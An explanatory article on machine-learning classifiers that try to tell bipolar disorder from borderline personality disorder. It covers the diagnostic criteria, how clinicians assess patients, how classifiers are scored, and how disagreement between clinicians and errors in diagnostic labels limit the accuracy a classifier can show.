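# Machine-learning classifiers of bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder

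## How the two disorders are diagnosed and what a classifier does

Bipolar disorder is a mood disorder with episodes of abnormally high mood and energy (mania or, in a milder form, hypomania) and episodes of depression. Borderline personality disorder, "borderline" for short, is a lasting pattern of unstable mood, relationships and self-image with impulsive behaviour. About 2.5% of men and 2.3% of women worldwide have bipolar disorder at some point in their lives, according to *Bipolar Disorders* (Coryell, 2026), an entry in a widely used medical manual. Zimmerman (2023), in *Borderline Personality Disorder (BPD)*, gives a median estimate of 2.7% for borderline in the United States and about 20% among psychiatric inpatients.

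Bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder can look much alike at a first appointment. A person who comes to a clinic after months of sudden mood changes, a spending spree and a relationship that ended badly could have either disorder, both or something else, and the clinician has to work out which. Researchers have built computer programs for the same task, most of them between 2018 and 2024, using mood ratings, movement, speech, writing or questionnaires. People now also type their history into a general-purpose language model and ask it which disorder they have. The value of any of these answers depends first on what the diagnosis consists of.

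### The criteria

Most research follows DSM-5-TR, the 2022 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. In its terms, as Coryell sets them out, a manic episode is at least a week of abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable mood together with increased energy or activity. A shorter period counts if the person needs to go into hospital. The person must also show at least three of seven further symptoms, or four if the mood is only irritable:

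- inflated self-esteem
- less need for sleep
- more talk than usual
- racing thoughts
- distractibility
- more goal-directed activity, or physical restlessness
- risky pursuits such as buying sprees or foolish investments

A manic episode must also badly impair the person's life, include psychotic symptoms such as delusions, or lead to a hospital stay. Hypomania has the same symptoms for at least four days, without psychosis, marked impairment or a hospital stay. A major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest.

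A person who has ever had a manic episode can be diagnosed with bipolar I disorder, with or without depression. Bipolar II requires at least one hypomanic episode and at least one major depressive episode, with no history of mania. Looser categories cover people who have clear bipolar features but don't meet these criteria. The diagnosis depends on the person's history, so someone who feels well on the day of the appointment and for the month after it can still have bipolar I disorder because of a three-week manic episode a decade ago.

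For borderline, the pattern must have begun by early adulthood, and the person must meet at least five of nine criteria. In plain words, following Zimmerman, they are:

- desperate efforts to avoid abandonment, whether the threat is real or not
- intense, unstable relationships in which the other person is by turns wonderful and worthless
- an unstable sense of self
- impulsiveness in at least two areas that could do the person harm, such as unsafe sex, binge eating or reckless driving
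- repeated suicidal acts, gestures or threats, or self-injury
- rapid changes of mood that usually last hours and rarely more than a few days
- a persistent feeling of emptiness
- anger that is out of proportion or hard to control
- brief paranoid thoughts, or severe dissociation (a sense of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings), under stress

A diagnosis of borderline personality disorder requires at least five of the nine criteria. These can be met in 256 different combinations, and two people with the diagnosis may share only one criterion. Unstable mood is only one criterion, so a person can be diagnosed without it. When mood is unstable, Zimmerman distinguishes the two disorders by how quickly moods change and what triggers them. Borderline moods change quickly in response to events, especially those between people. Bipolar moods last longer, react less to events, and often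 come with marked changes in energy and activity. Several other symptoms occur in both disorders, and in practice the two are harder to tell apart than the manual's wording suggests.

The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, no longer has a separate borderline diagnosis. Clinicians decide whether a person has a personality disorder and then grade it as mild, moderate or severe (Swales, 2022, *Personality Disorder Diagnoses in ICD-11*). They can also describe prominent traits, such as disinhibition, and add a "borderline pattern" specifier, which draws on many of the DSM criteria (Clark, 2025, *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*). The same patient may therefore appear as "borderline personality disorder" in one set of records and as "moderate personality disorder", with or without the specifier, in another. The DSM already contains an alternative model based on degrees of impairment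 and on traits, and Clark thinks it likely, though far from certain, that a model of this kind will replace the present categories.

### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

No biological marker separates the two disorders. *The Limits between Bipolar Disorder and Borderline Personality Disorder* (Sanches, 2019) found no well-established marker for either, and none has entered routine use since. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a proposal to add genetics, brain imaging, blood markers and wearable-device data to later editions of the manual. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*, the association's paper describes such markers as not validated for routine use.

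Clinicians order laboratory tests to rule out other causes. Coryell recommends a check for stimulants and thyroid tests, because an overactive thyroid can produce a state that resembles mania. Corticosteroids can have the same effect. A positive drug test does not rule out bipolar disorder, since the drug may have triggered an episode in someone who already has the disorder. The clinician therefore also looks for symptoms unrelated to drug use.

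The rest of the assessment is history-taking, as described in the American Psychiatric Association's *Assessment and Determination of Treatment Plan*, a chapter of its guideline on borderline personality disorder. The clinician asks why the person has come, when the symptoms began, how long they last and what course they have taken, then asks about earlier treatment, substance use, trauma, relationships and family history. This often takes several visits. Old records, other clinicians and, normally with the patient's permission, relatives and friends can confirm or correct the account. Relatives are particularly important when bipolar disorder is possible. Coryell points out that some people who come in depressed do not mention an earlier hypomanic or manic episode unless asked specifically, and that relatives are more likely to bring up the spending or sexual escapades.

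Tsyngauz, Chiu and Faruqui (2023), in *Importance of Longitudinal Assessments in a Case of Comorbid Polysubstance Use Disorder*, describe a 44-year-old woman whose diagnosis depended on information of this sort. She had carried a diagnosis of bipolar disorder for years. She then left home abruptly to start a marijuana business several states away, and for more than a week she showed elevated mood, grandiosity and little need for sleep. These symptoms fit the description of a manic episode, and a clinician who met her only once, during that week, would have had good grounds for diagnosing bipolar I. Later visits revealed that she had planned the move months ahead and had been using drugs heavily. Earlier psychiatrists' notes and talks with her family showed that her mood rose and fell within the day and did not stay high for days at a time. Her psychiatrist concluded that she had borderline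 personality disorder.

Clinicians ordinarily choose their own questions, but researchers usually want a more repeatable method and use a structured interview, which has fixed questions and scoring rules. In the SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM), a trained interviewer goes through the DSM criteria one at a time and can follow up unclear replies. A companion version covers the personality disorders. The MINI (Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview) is much shorter and consists mostly of yes-or-no questions. Its standard version covers mania and hypomania but not borderline personality disorder, so researchers who use only the MINI cannot tell which of their bipolar patients also have borderline. The IPDE (International Personality Disorder Examination) covers only personality disorders, and the interviewer usually counts a trait only if it has lasted at least five years.

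In such an interview, interviewers ask every patient about past hypomania, including those who came about something else, and have less freedom to apply the criteria in their own way. They still rely on what the patient remembers and is willing to tell, and disagree with one another to some extent.

### Why the distinction matters

The diagnosis largely determines which treatment comes first. Medication is the main treatment for bipolar disorder. Coryell lists lithium and quetiapine among the first choices, advises everyone with bipolar I to stay on medication after an episode ends, and regards psychotherapy as a support to medication. Antidepressants alone are not recommended for bipolar depression.

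Psychotherapy is the first treatment for borderline personality disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guideline for the Treatment of Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder*, published in November 2024, recommends a structured psychotherapy aimed at the disorder's core features, such as dialectical behaviour therapy, which combines individual and group sessions. It advises using medication for a limited time, against a specific, measurable symptom, and alongside psychotherapy. A person with borderline personality disorder who is misdiagnosed with bipolar disorder may therefore take drugs for years, with their side effects, for little benefit. The opposite mistake can leave someone with bipolar disorder without medication that would help prevent the next episode. People who have both disorders need treatment for both.

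### What a classifier does

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to categories. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, each with a month of daily mood ratings on a phone and a diagnosis of either bipolar disorder or borderline personality disorder, which serves as the label. The program cannot use the raw ratings, so the researchers condense them into a few numbers per person, called features, such as the average mood, the typical day-to-day change, and the longest run of days with raised mood. Features can come from almost anything that a device records. *Digital Tools to Facilitate the Detection and Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* (de Azevedo Cardoso, Kochhar and colleagues, 2024) mentions phone calls, location, movement, speech and facial expressions.

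Training is the search for a rule that leads from the features to the label. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the rule is a weighted sum:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here the x's are a patient's features, the w's are weights and b is a constant. A second formula, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score points to borderline. The program starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and adjusts each weight slightly to bring the two closer. If the patients labeled borderline tend to have larger day-to-day changes in mood, the weight on that feature will usually rise. A threshold, often 0.5, then converts the score into an answer. Other methods use decision trees or neural networks instead of the weighted sum, but like the weighted sum, they fit their output to the labels and don't need the criteria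 in the manual.

A flexible program can also learn patterns that occur in its training sample by chance. If most of the borderline patients in the sample happened to record their mood ratings in December, the classifier may treat a seasonal dip in mood as a sign of borderline personality disorder. It will then do well on those patients and badly on new ones. Researchers guard against this with held-out testing, in which they train the classifier on some of the patients and score it only on the rest.

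With 100 patients, testing on one held-out group of 20 gives an unreliable estimate of performance, so researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the patients into five groups of 20, train the classifier on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once. Each patient then has a score from a version of the classifier trained without their data. All the data from one person must stay in the same group, or the classifier may succeed by recognising the person. Because all 100 patients come from a single clinic, the result is little guide to how well the classifier would work at another.

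Testing a classifier means comparing its answers with a reference standard, the procedure that supplies the right answers. For a program that examines photographs of moles, the reference standard can be a biopsy, which gives information that no photograph contains. Bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder have no comparable test, so the reference standard is a clinician's diagnosis or a structured interview, usually the same one that supplied the training labels. A perfect score would mean that the classifier matched that diagnosis every time, but it would not establish that the diagnosis identifies a real and distinct condition.

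### Reading the scores

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 30 have been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder and 70 with bipolar disorder, based on a structured interview. A classifier has also predicted which of the two disorders each patient has.

| | Interview: borderline | Interview: bipolar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: borderline | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| Classifier: bipolar | 9 | 56 | 65 |
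| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that agree with the reference standard, here (21 + 56) / 100, or 77%. Answering "bipolar" for everybody, without using any features, would be right 70 times out of 100, so using the month of mood ratings gives seven more correct answers.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the target disorder whom the classifier flags. If the target is borderline personality disorder, sensitivity is 21 out of 30, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the target disorder whom the classifier does not flag, which here is 56 out of 70, or 80%. The rule that labels everyone bipolar has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. If bipolar disorder were the target instead, the classifier's sensitivity would be 80% and its specificity 70%, so readers need to know which disorder a paper treats as the target.

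These figures also depend on the threshold, even when the patients' scores stay the same. Suppose the researchers lower it, and the classifier flags 27 of the 30 borderline patients but also 31 of the 70 bipolar ones. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 56%, and accuracy drops to 66%, which is worse than the constant guess.

The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person with the label above a random person without it. The table's patients form 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one borderline and one bipolar patient. If the borderline patient has the higher score in 1,722 of them, the AUC is 0.82. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The constant rule also has an AUC of 0.5, because it gives everyone the same score and a tie counts as half. The AUC is useful for comparing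 classifiers, but a clinician still needs a threshold to classify an individual patient.

All four measures are calculated as if the interviewer's diagnoses, shown in the table's columns, were correct. If the interviewer misdiagnosed a patient, a classifier's correct diagnosis of that patient counts as an error.

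## How far clinicians agree, and how label errors limit measured accuracy

No test reveals which of a classifier's labels are wrong diagnoses. With a few assumptions, though, researchers can estimate how accurate the labels are from how often two clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis. They can then estimate the score that even a perfect classifier would get against those labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

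A plain percentage flatters the clinicians, because two people who guessed would still agree some of the time. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses 50 with bipolar disorder and 50 with borderline. If they had tossed coins, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa measures how far they got from that chance level towards complete agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

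Here pₒ is the share of patients on whom the clinicians agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, calculated from how often each clinician gives each diagnosis. If the clinicians agree on 78 of 100 patients and pₑ is 0.50, kappa is (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa also depends on how common the diagnosis is. If each clinician diagnoses borderline in only 10 of the 100 patients, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Agreement on 90 patients then gives a kappa of 0.44, compared with 0.80 if each clinician diagnoses borderline in half the patients. In *The Swedish bipolar collection (SWEBIC)* (Landén, Joas and colleagues, 2025), three psychiatrists read the medical records of patients from Sweden's national register for bipolar disorder. They agreed about 99% of the time on whether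 a patient had any psychiatric disorder, but kappa was 0 because almost every patient had one, and chance alone would have produced nearly the same agreement.

### Two interviews with the same patient

The most direct figures for these two disorders come from the field trials that the American Psychiatric Association ran at 11 centres in the United States and Canada before it published DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke and colleagues, 2013) reports that the trials enrolled 2,246 patients, and that over 86% of them had two diagnostic interviews, each with a different clinician, between four hours and two weeks apart. The researchers chose this gap to keep the two diagnoses independent while leaving little time for patients to fall ill or recover in between. The clinicians did not know the patients' earlier diagnoses. They interviewed in their usual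 way and then went through a computerised checklist of the criteria. According to *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial that accompanied the results, the clinicians had to decide after a single interview with minimal information from anyone else. They therefore largely lacked the old records and relatives' accounts that often settle a bipolar diagnosis.

Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, reported these results for adults:

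| Disorder | Site | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar I | Mayo Clinic | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.85 |
| Bipolar I | San Antonio | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| Bipolar I | Pooled | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Borderline | Toronto | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| Borderline | Houston | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.51 |
| Borderline | Pooled | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 |

Regier and colleagues urged caution about both pooled figures because, for each disorder, the intervals at the two sites do not overlap. Pooling makes sense when two sites give noisy measurements of the same quantity, but here the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain. The pooled kappa of 0.56 does not describe agreement at either the Mayo Clinic or San Antonio, and two sites are too few to estimate agreement at a third.

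The trials did not establish why the sites differed. The Mayo patients came partly from a specialist mood clinic, while the San Antonio patients came from general psychiatry and veterans' services. In Houston, many patients had several disorders at once. Regier and colleagues point out that one clinician may list every disorder whose criteria a patient meets, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. The two clinicians then agree only on post-traumatic stress. Regier and colleagues suggest this as a reason for low kappas in depression and alcohol use disorder, and it could also apply to borderline. Of the 44 Houston patients who entered the trial as borderline cases and had both interviews, 19 did not receive the diagnosis from either clinician.

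The borderline figures also may not apply to the standard diagnosis, because the clinicians were testing a proposed definition based on personality traits, while the published manual kept the nine older criteria. There is no usable estimate for bipolar II, because the Mayo Clinic's kappa of 0.40 had a wide interval, from 0.09 to 0.64.

Both pooled kappas are "good" on the trials' own scale, where the word covers values from 0.40 to 0.59. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* that leading researchers in the 1970s called only values above 0.7 satisfactory.

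### Two clinicians with the same information

The ICD-11 trials found higher agreement. In *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Keeley and colleagues, 2018), 339 clinicians in 13 countries assessed 1,806 adult patients. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. The study covered psychotic, mood, anxiety and stress-related disorders, so it has no figure for borderline personality disorder. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* (2025) notes that both clinicians attended the same interview, which made the test easier because they relied on the same clinical information.

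When two clinicians rate the same interview, they can disagree only about how to interpret the patient's answers. In separate interviews, the patient might mention a week of little sleep and wild spending to one clinician and forget it with the other, or only one clinician might ask about it. Results from shared interviews are therefore no guide to whether a different clinic would give the patient the same diagnosis.

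Doctors often disagree on a diagnosis even when they read the same case description. In 2025, Boberg's group sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 ICD-10 diagnoses. Agreement was 0.48 on a scale interpreted like kappa, which means that two doctors gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Psychiatrists did not do significantly better than trainees, nor did doctors with more years of practice.

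The single bipolar case was among the easiest, with 94% of answers matching the diagnosis that the researchers had agreed on in advance. For the case of emotionally unstable personality disorder, the ICD-10 diagnosis that covers borderline personality disorder, 72% of answers were correct, even though the researchers also accepted paranoid or dissocial personality disorder. One written case per disorder is weak evidence. The cases were also written to meet the diagnostic criteria, while real patients often meet them only partly or describe their symptoms badly.

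### Where the labels come from

Researchers who build classifiers rarely have two independent interviews for each patient. They usually take their labels from one research interview, diagnosis codes in clinic records, or patients' own reports of an earlier diagnosis. The research interview is probably the most accurate source and the patient's report the least.

Trained interviewers can agree closely. *Rapid cycling as a feature of bipolar disorder and comorbid migraine* reports a mean kappa of 0.85 for diagnoses based on an interview and case notes in 20 cases. Agreement varies more for the structured interview for personality disorders, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.98 in the studies that *A cluster analysis of attachment styles* cites. A paper that reports only that its patients had "a structured interview" has therefore not shown that its borderline labels are reliable.

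The accuracy of labels taken from clinic records depends heavily on the rule that turns diagnostic codes into labels, and a single code is weak evidence of bipolar disorder. Castro and colleagues (2015), in *Validation of Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Bipolar Disorder Cases and Controls*, started with 52,235 patients at Boston-area hospitals who had at least one code for bipolar or manic disorder. Three psychiatrists read the notes of 209 of them, chosen at random from those with suitable psychiatric notes. They judged 132 to have bipolar disorder, but had low confidence in more than a third of those diagnoses.

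The researchers then wrote stricter rules and tested them against structured, in-person interviews with 190 people. The clinicians who conducted the interviews did not know how each person had been selected. Some people were recruited because they reported schizophrenia or depression, so the interviewers could not assume that everyone had bipolar disorder. The best rule combined codes with phrases in the notes, and the interviews confirmed bipolar disorder in 40 of the 47 people it selected. The weakest rule accepted two codes from a single episode of care, along with suitable medication, and the interviews confirmed the disorder in four of eight people.

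None of the 20 comparison patients had bipolar disorder, but the rule selected only people with no psychiatric history, so this result provides little evidence about whether the records can distinguish bipolar disorder from borderline personality disorder. The rules for bipolar cases accounted for competing diagnostic codes, including those for depression and schizophrenia, but not for borderline personality disorder. A patient with borderline personality disorder whom a clinic had repeatedly coded and treated as bipolar could therefore meet these rules.

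The Swedish register's labels were more reliable for bipolar disorder as a whole than for its subtypes. Treating psychiatrists, usually specialists in bipolar disorder, enter the diagnoses. Landén and colleagues' panel confirmed some form of bipolar disorder in 95 of the 102 patients whose records allowed a judgement. It confirmed about 85% of the bipolar I labels, 64% of the bipolar II labels and 14% of the labels for unspecified bipolar disorder. A classifier trained on such a register to separate bipolar II from borderline personality disorder would therefore learn from many doubtful bipolar II labels.

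In *Is Bipolar Disorder Overdiagnosed?* (2008), Zimmerman and colleagues used the SCID to interview 700 psychiatric outpatients in Rhode Island. The patients had also reported on a questionnaire whether a health professional had ever diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. The interviewers did not see the answers.

| | Interview: bipolar | Interview: not bipolar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an earlier diagnosis | 63 | 82 | 145 |
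| Reported none | 27 | 528 | 555 |
| Total | 90 | 610 | 700 |

The interview confirmed bipolar disorder in 63 of the 145 patients who had reported a diagnosis of it (43.4%), and found it in 27 who had not. The patients' reports and the interview therefore agreed for 591 of 700 patients, or 84%, but 72% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.45. Two interviewers at the same interview reached a kappa of 0.85 in a subsample of 48 patients.

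A patient's report of a past diagnosis can be misleading for several reasons. The original clinician may have been mistaken, may have used a broader definition than the manual's, or may have mentioned bipolar disorder only as a possibility, which the patient remembers as a diagnosis. A later clinician may also have corrected the diagnosis. The researchers cannot distinguish these cases because they did not check the old records. Collections of social media posts by people who say they have bipolar disorder also rely on self-reported diagnoses, and they involve no clinic visit.

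Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that an interview held on one day can miss an old hypomanic episode, particularly when the patient is depressed and remembers past highs poorly. To test whether the interview was right when it disagreed with a patient's reported diagnosis, they looked at relatives, since bipolar disorder runs in families. The estimated lifetime risk of bipolar disorder in parents, siblings and children was 8.0% for patients whom the interview identified as bipolar, 3.5% for those whose reported diagnosis it did not confirm, and 2.5% for those with neither a reported nor an interview diagnosis. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

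This supports the interview, but not completely. A risk of 3.5% is about what one would expect if a fifth of the unconfirmed group did have bipolar disorder, but the numbers are so small that the true share could be zero or much higher. The information about relatives also came from the patients themselves.

Other comparisons also found limited agreement between clinicians' diagnoses and structured interviews. Ghouse, Sanches and colleagues (2013), in *Overdiagnosis of Bipolar Disorder*, cite an earlier outpatient study in which a structured interview confirmed 34% of clinicians' bipolar diagnoses. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews*, pooled studies that compared the two kinds of interview and rated their agreement on bipolar disorder as only fair.

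### From kappa to a ceiling on the score

Suppose that every patient in a clinic truly has either bipolar disorder or borderline, and that half have each. Each clinician gives the right diagnosis with probability s, whichever disorder the patient has, and one clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. The two agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

pₒ = s² + (1 − s)²

Each gives each diagnosis half the time, so pₑ is 0.5. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

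κ = [s² + (1 − s)² − 0.5] / 0.5 = (2s − 1)²

and therefore s = (1 + √κ) / 2. With the pooled borderline kappa of 0.54, s is about 0.87, so each clinician would be right about 87% of the time. (Two clinicians who were each wrong 87% of the time would agree just as often. Kappa cannot rule that out, but it is reasonable to assume that trained clinicians do better than a coin.)

Now score a classifier against one such clinician's labels. A perfect classifier matches every correct label and no incorrect one, so it scores 87%. For a classifier that is right with probability c, and whose errors are unrelated to the clinician's, the measured accuracy m is

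m = cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)

Suppose a classifier correctly diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients, and 13% of the labels are wrong, both among those 900 and among the other 100. Of the 900 correct diagnoses, 783 match the label and count as successes, while 117 count as errors because the label is wrong. Of the 100 incorrect diagnoses, 13 count as successes because the label is wrong too. The measured accuracy is therefore (783 + 13) / 1,000, or about 80%.

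The two formulas combine into m − 0.5 = (c − 0.5)√κ, so label errors shrink the classifier's measured advantage over a coin toss to √κ times its true size.

| Kappa between clinicians | Accuracy of each clinician, and score of a perfect classifier | Score of a classifier that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (Houston) | 79% | 73% |
| 0.54 (pooled) | 87% | 79% |
| 0.75 (Toronto) | 93% | 85% |

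(The 79% in the middle row is the score from the example above, calculated without rounding s to 87%.) The same classifier could score twelve points higher in Toronto than in Houston purely because of the labels. A second, equally good clinician would match the first one's labels only 77% of the time, so a classifier that scores 80% against a single clinician may agree with that clinician at least as often as a colleague would.

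These figures rest on assumptions that do not hold in real clinics. One is that each diagnosis applies to half the patients. In the field trials, clinicians diagnosed bipolar I in about a quarter of patients and borderline in 4% to 8%. If only one patient in ten had the disorder, clinicians who were right 87% of the time would reach a kappa of about 0.30, which the equal-classes formula would convert to an accuracy of 77%, ten points too low. Clinicians in the trials also judged whether each disorder was present in patients with all sorts of conditions, whereas the classifiers discussed here choose between two disorders. Clinicians may also be better at recognising one disorder than the other. The 87% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

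The calculation also assumes that each patient has one correct label, which is not true of a patient with both disorders when the label must be one or the other. If the two categories do not correspond to distinct conditions, s is not the probability of anything definite, even though clinicians may still agree very well about which patients belong in each.

### When the classifier makes the clinicians' mistakes

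The most important assumption is that the two clinicians' errors are unrelated. Clarke and colleagues called this assumption crucial to estimating reliability, but it is doubtful even when the clinicians interview the patient separately. A patient who has forgotten a hypomanic episode, or prefers not to talk about it, may leave it out of both interviews. The clinicians then make the same mistake, which counts as agreement and raises kappa without making the diagnosis more accurate.

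A classifier can learn clinicians' mistakes from its labels. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients have bipolar disorder and the other 500 have borderline personality disorder. Clinicians mislabel as bipolar the 130 borderline patients who have spending sprees and sudden high spirits, but label everyone else correctly, so 87% of the labels are correct. Measured against these labels, a classifier that always finds the true diagnosis scores 87%, while one that learns to call those 130 patients bipolar scores 100%, even though it is right about only 870 patients.

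Partial copying has a similar effect. A classifier that is wrong about 130 patients scores about 77% if its errors are unrelated to the clinicians'. If 100 of its 130 errors are the same as theirs, it scores 94%, although it is no more accurate. A score above the ceiling that a study's labels seem to allow therefore does not, on its own, show that the classifier is more accurate than the clinicians. The classifier may be copying their errors, or the ceiling may be too low for one of the other reasons above.

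There is good evidence that clinicians' errors follow patterns, one of which is diagnosing bipolar disorder in patients who have borderline personality disorder. Ghouse and colleagues' review includes a 2010 study of outpatients in which 40% of those with borderline had wrongly received a bipolar diagnosis. *Psychiatric Diagnoses in Patients Previously Overdiagnosed With Bipolar Disorder* (Zimmerman, 2009) found that many psychiatric disorders, borderline in particular, were more common in patients whose bipolar diagnosis was not confirmed. The 2008 paper suggests that clinicians who are unsure between the two may lean towards the disorder that responds to medication, and that drug companies' warnings about missed bipolar disorder would encourage this. The study did not test this hypothesis.

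Theodore, Basco and Biggan (2012), in *Diagnostic Disagreements in Bipolar Disorder*, studied 120 community clinic patients whom at least one assessor had diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The assessors disagreed about 33% of patients without a substance use disorder and 61% of those with both alcohol and drug problems. Disagreement was also more common for patients under 30. The groups were small, and several of the study's other comparisons were not statistically significant.

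Diagnostic errors in records can also be more common in some groups. *Penetrance and Pleiotropy of Polygenic Risk Scores* (2022) compared the codes of US veterans with structured interviews. The most frequent diagnosis in the record was wrong for 507 of 5,425 veterans with bipolar I, or 9.3%. Most of these had been coded as having schizoaffective disorder, which combines mood episodes with psychosis, and they were more often men and more often of African ancestry. A classifier trained on such codes could learn to repeat the disparity, and a test on similar codes would count the repeated errors as correct.

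### What averages out in training

Random label errors do less harm in training than in testing. Suppose people with borderline personality disorder have an average daily mood change of 2.0 points on some scale, and people with bipolar disorder 1.0. If 13% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, the people labelled borderline will average 1.87 and those labelled bipolar 1.13. The difference shrinks from 1.0 to 0.74, but the borderline group still has the higher average. With enough patients, the classifier will put its dividing line in the right place.

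Suppose 60% of patients with a certain set of mood ratings have borderline personality disorder. If 13% of patients in each group are randomly mislabelled, 57% of those with these ratings will carry the borderline label. That is still a majority, so the best prediction is still borderline. A classifier trained on these labels can become more accurate than the labels themselves, because it learns what mislabelled patients have in common with the others. However, when the difference between the groups is modest, a study with these label errors needs roughly 1.8 times as many patients to detect it with the same certainty.

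This works only if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. If clinicians call 26% of borderline patients bipolar at random and never make the opposite mistake, only 44% of the people in the example will carry the borderline label, and the classifier will classify them all as bipolar. It may still rank patients correctly, and researchers who know the error rates can correct the classifications by lowering the threshold for predicting borderline. If the mistakes depend on the patients' features, as with the spending sprees, the classifier learns them as part of the rule, and training it on more patients labelled the same way reinforces them.

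Even random label errors are a problem in small samples. A flexible classifier trained on 60 patients, eight of them mislabelled, can fit the eight wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

This averaging does not help when researchers score the classifier. A larger test group gives a more precise estimate of agreement with the labels, but the estimate still falls below the true accuracy by the same amount. The scores therefore cannot reveal whether a classifier has become more accurate than its labels.

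### What more raters and statistical models can repair

Using the majority diagnosis of several clinicians can reduce label errors. If each clinician is right 87% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 95% of the time with three clinicians and about 98% with five. A perfect classifier would then score about 95% against the majority of three, compared with 87% against a single clinician. But if the clinicians all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

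Panels usually fall in between, because their members tend to work from the same material. Landén and colleagues' three psychiatrists first judged each record separately, and agreed 83% of the time on whether the patient had bipolar disorder. They then settled their differences in meetings with a fourth. This procedure corrects a hasty reading or an idiosyncratic view of the criteria, but it cannot add an episode that is missing from the record because the treating psychiatrist never asked about it. The panel could not decide in nine of 111 cases, and it reached a definite subtype in only 70. Discussion can also make the members' opinions less independent, if the others defer to the most senior or most confident person.

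Latent class models treat the true diagnosis as an unobserved category and use the agreement between several imperfect sources to estimate how accurate each one is. Two sources are not enough without further assumptions, because the model has five unknowns (how common the disorder is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each source) and a two-by-two table supplies only three independent numbers. With three sources, the model has seven unknowns and the data supply seven independent numbers.

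If the two disorders are equally common, the sources' errors are unrelated, and each source is equally accurate for both disorders, the kappa between any two sources is (2s₁ − 1)(2s₂ − 1), where s₁ and s₂ are their accuracies. Suppose a research interview is right 95% of the time, the clinic record 85% and the patient's report 75%. The kappas will be 0.63 between interview and record, 0.45 between interview and report, and 0.35 between record and report. Researchers can work out each source's accuracy from these kappas without knowing any patient's true diagnosis. For the interview, (2s − 1)² = 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, which gives an accuracy of 95%.

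But patients often report what their clinic told them, so the record and the report will share errors. If this raised the kappa between them from 0.35 to 0.60 and nothing else changed, the same calculation would put the interview's accuracy at 84% and the record's at 96%. The record would rank above the interview despite being less accurate, because the model treats any agreement as evidence of accuracy. With three sources, fitting the basic model uses all the information in the data, so none is left to test the assumption that errors are unrelated. More elaborate models allow for some shared errors, but they need more sources or outside knowledge about which errors are shared. Adding a language model as another rater would not solve this if it had learned from clinicians' writing.

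Only new information can reveal an error that every source shares. In the community clinic that Theodore and colleagues studied, a nurse conducted a structured interview, drew up a timeline of each patient's symptoms and substance use, and then went through the medical records. An expert reviewed the material and interviewed the patient again. The timeline could show, for instance, whether the high moods began before or after the drug use. Such an assessment is too expensive for every patient in a large training set, but it is more feasible for the smaller group used to test the finished classifier, where label errors do not average out.

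## Where bipolar and borderline personality disorder overlap

Clinicians mistake borderline personality disorder for bipolar disorder partly because mood instability, impulsivity, self-harm and irritability occur in both. A classifier that relies on these symptoms also has difficulty distinguishing the two.

### Symptoms in common

Almost everyone with borderline personality disorder has unstable moods. *Screening for borderline personality disorder in psychiatric outpatients* (Zimmerman, Balling and Dalrymple, 2019) found that, of the nine borderline criteria, unstable mood identified the most cases among patients with depression or bipolar disorder, and that its absence ruled borderline out. Having unstable moods is much weaker evidence for borderline, because people with bipolar disorder have them too. Clinicians can also ask which moods alternate, as well as how long each mood lasts and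 what triggers it. *Self‐report screening instruments differentiate bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder* (Palmer, Pahwa and colleagues, 2021) cites research that links borderline with shifts from anger to normal mood, and bipolar disorder with shifts from normal mood into depression or elation.

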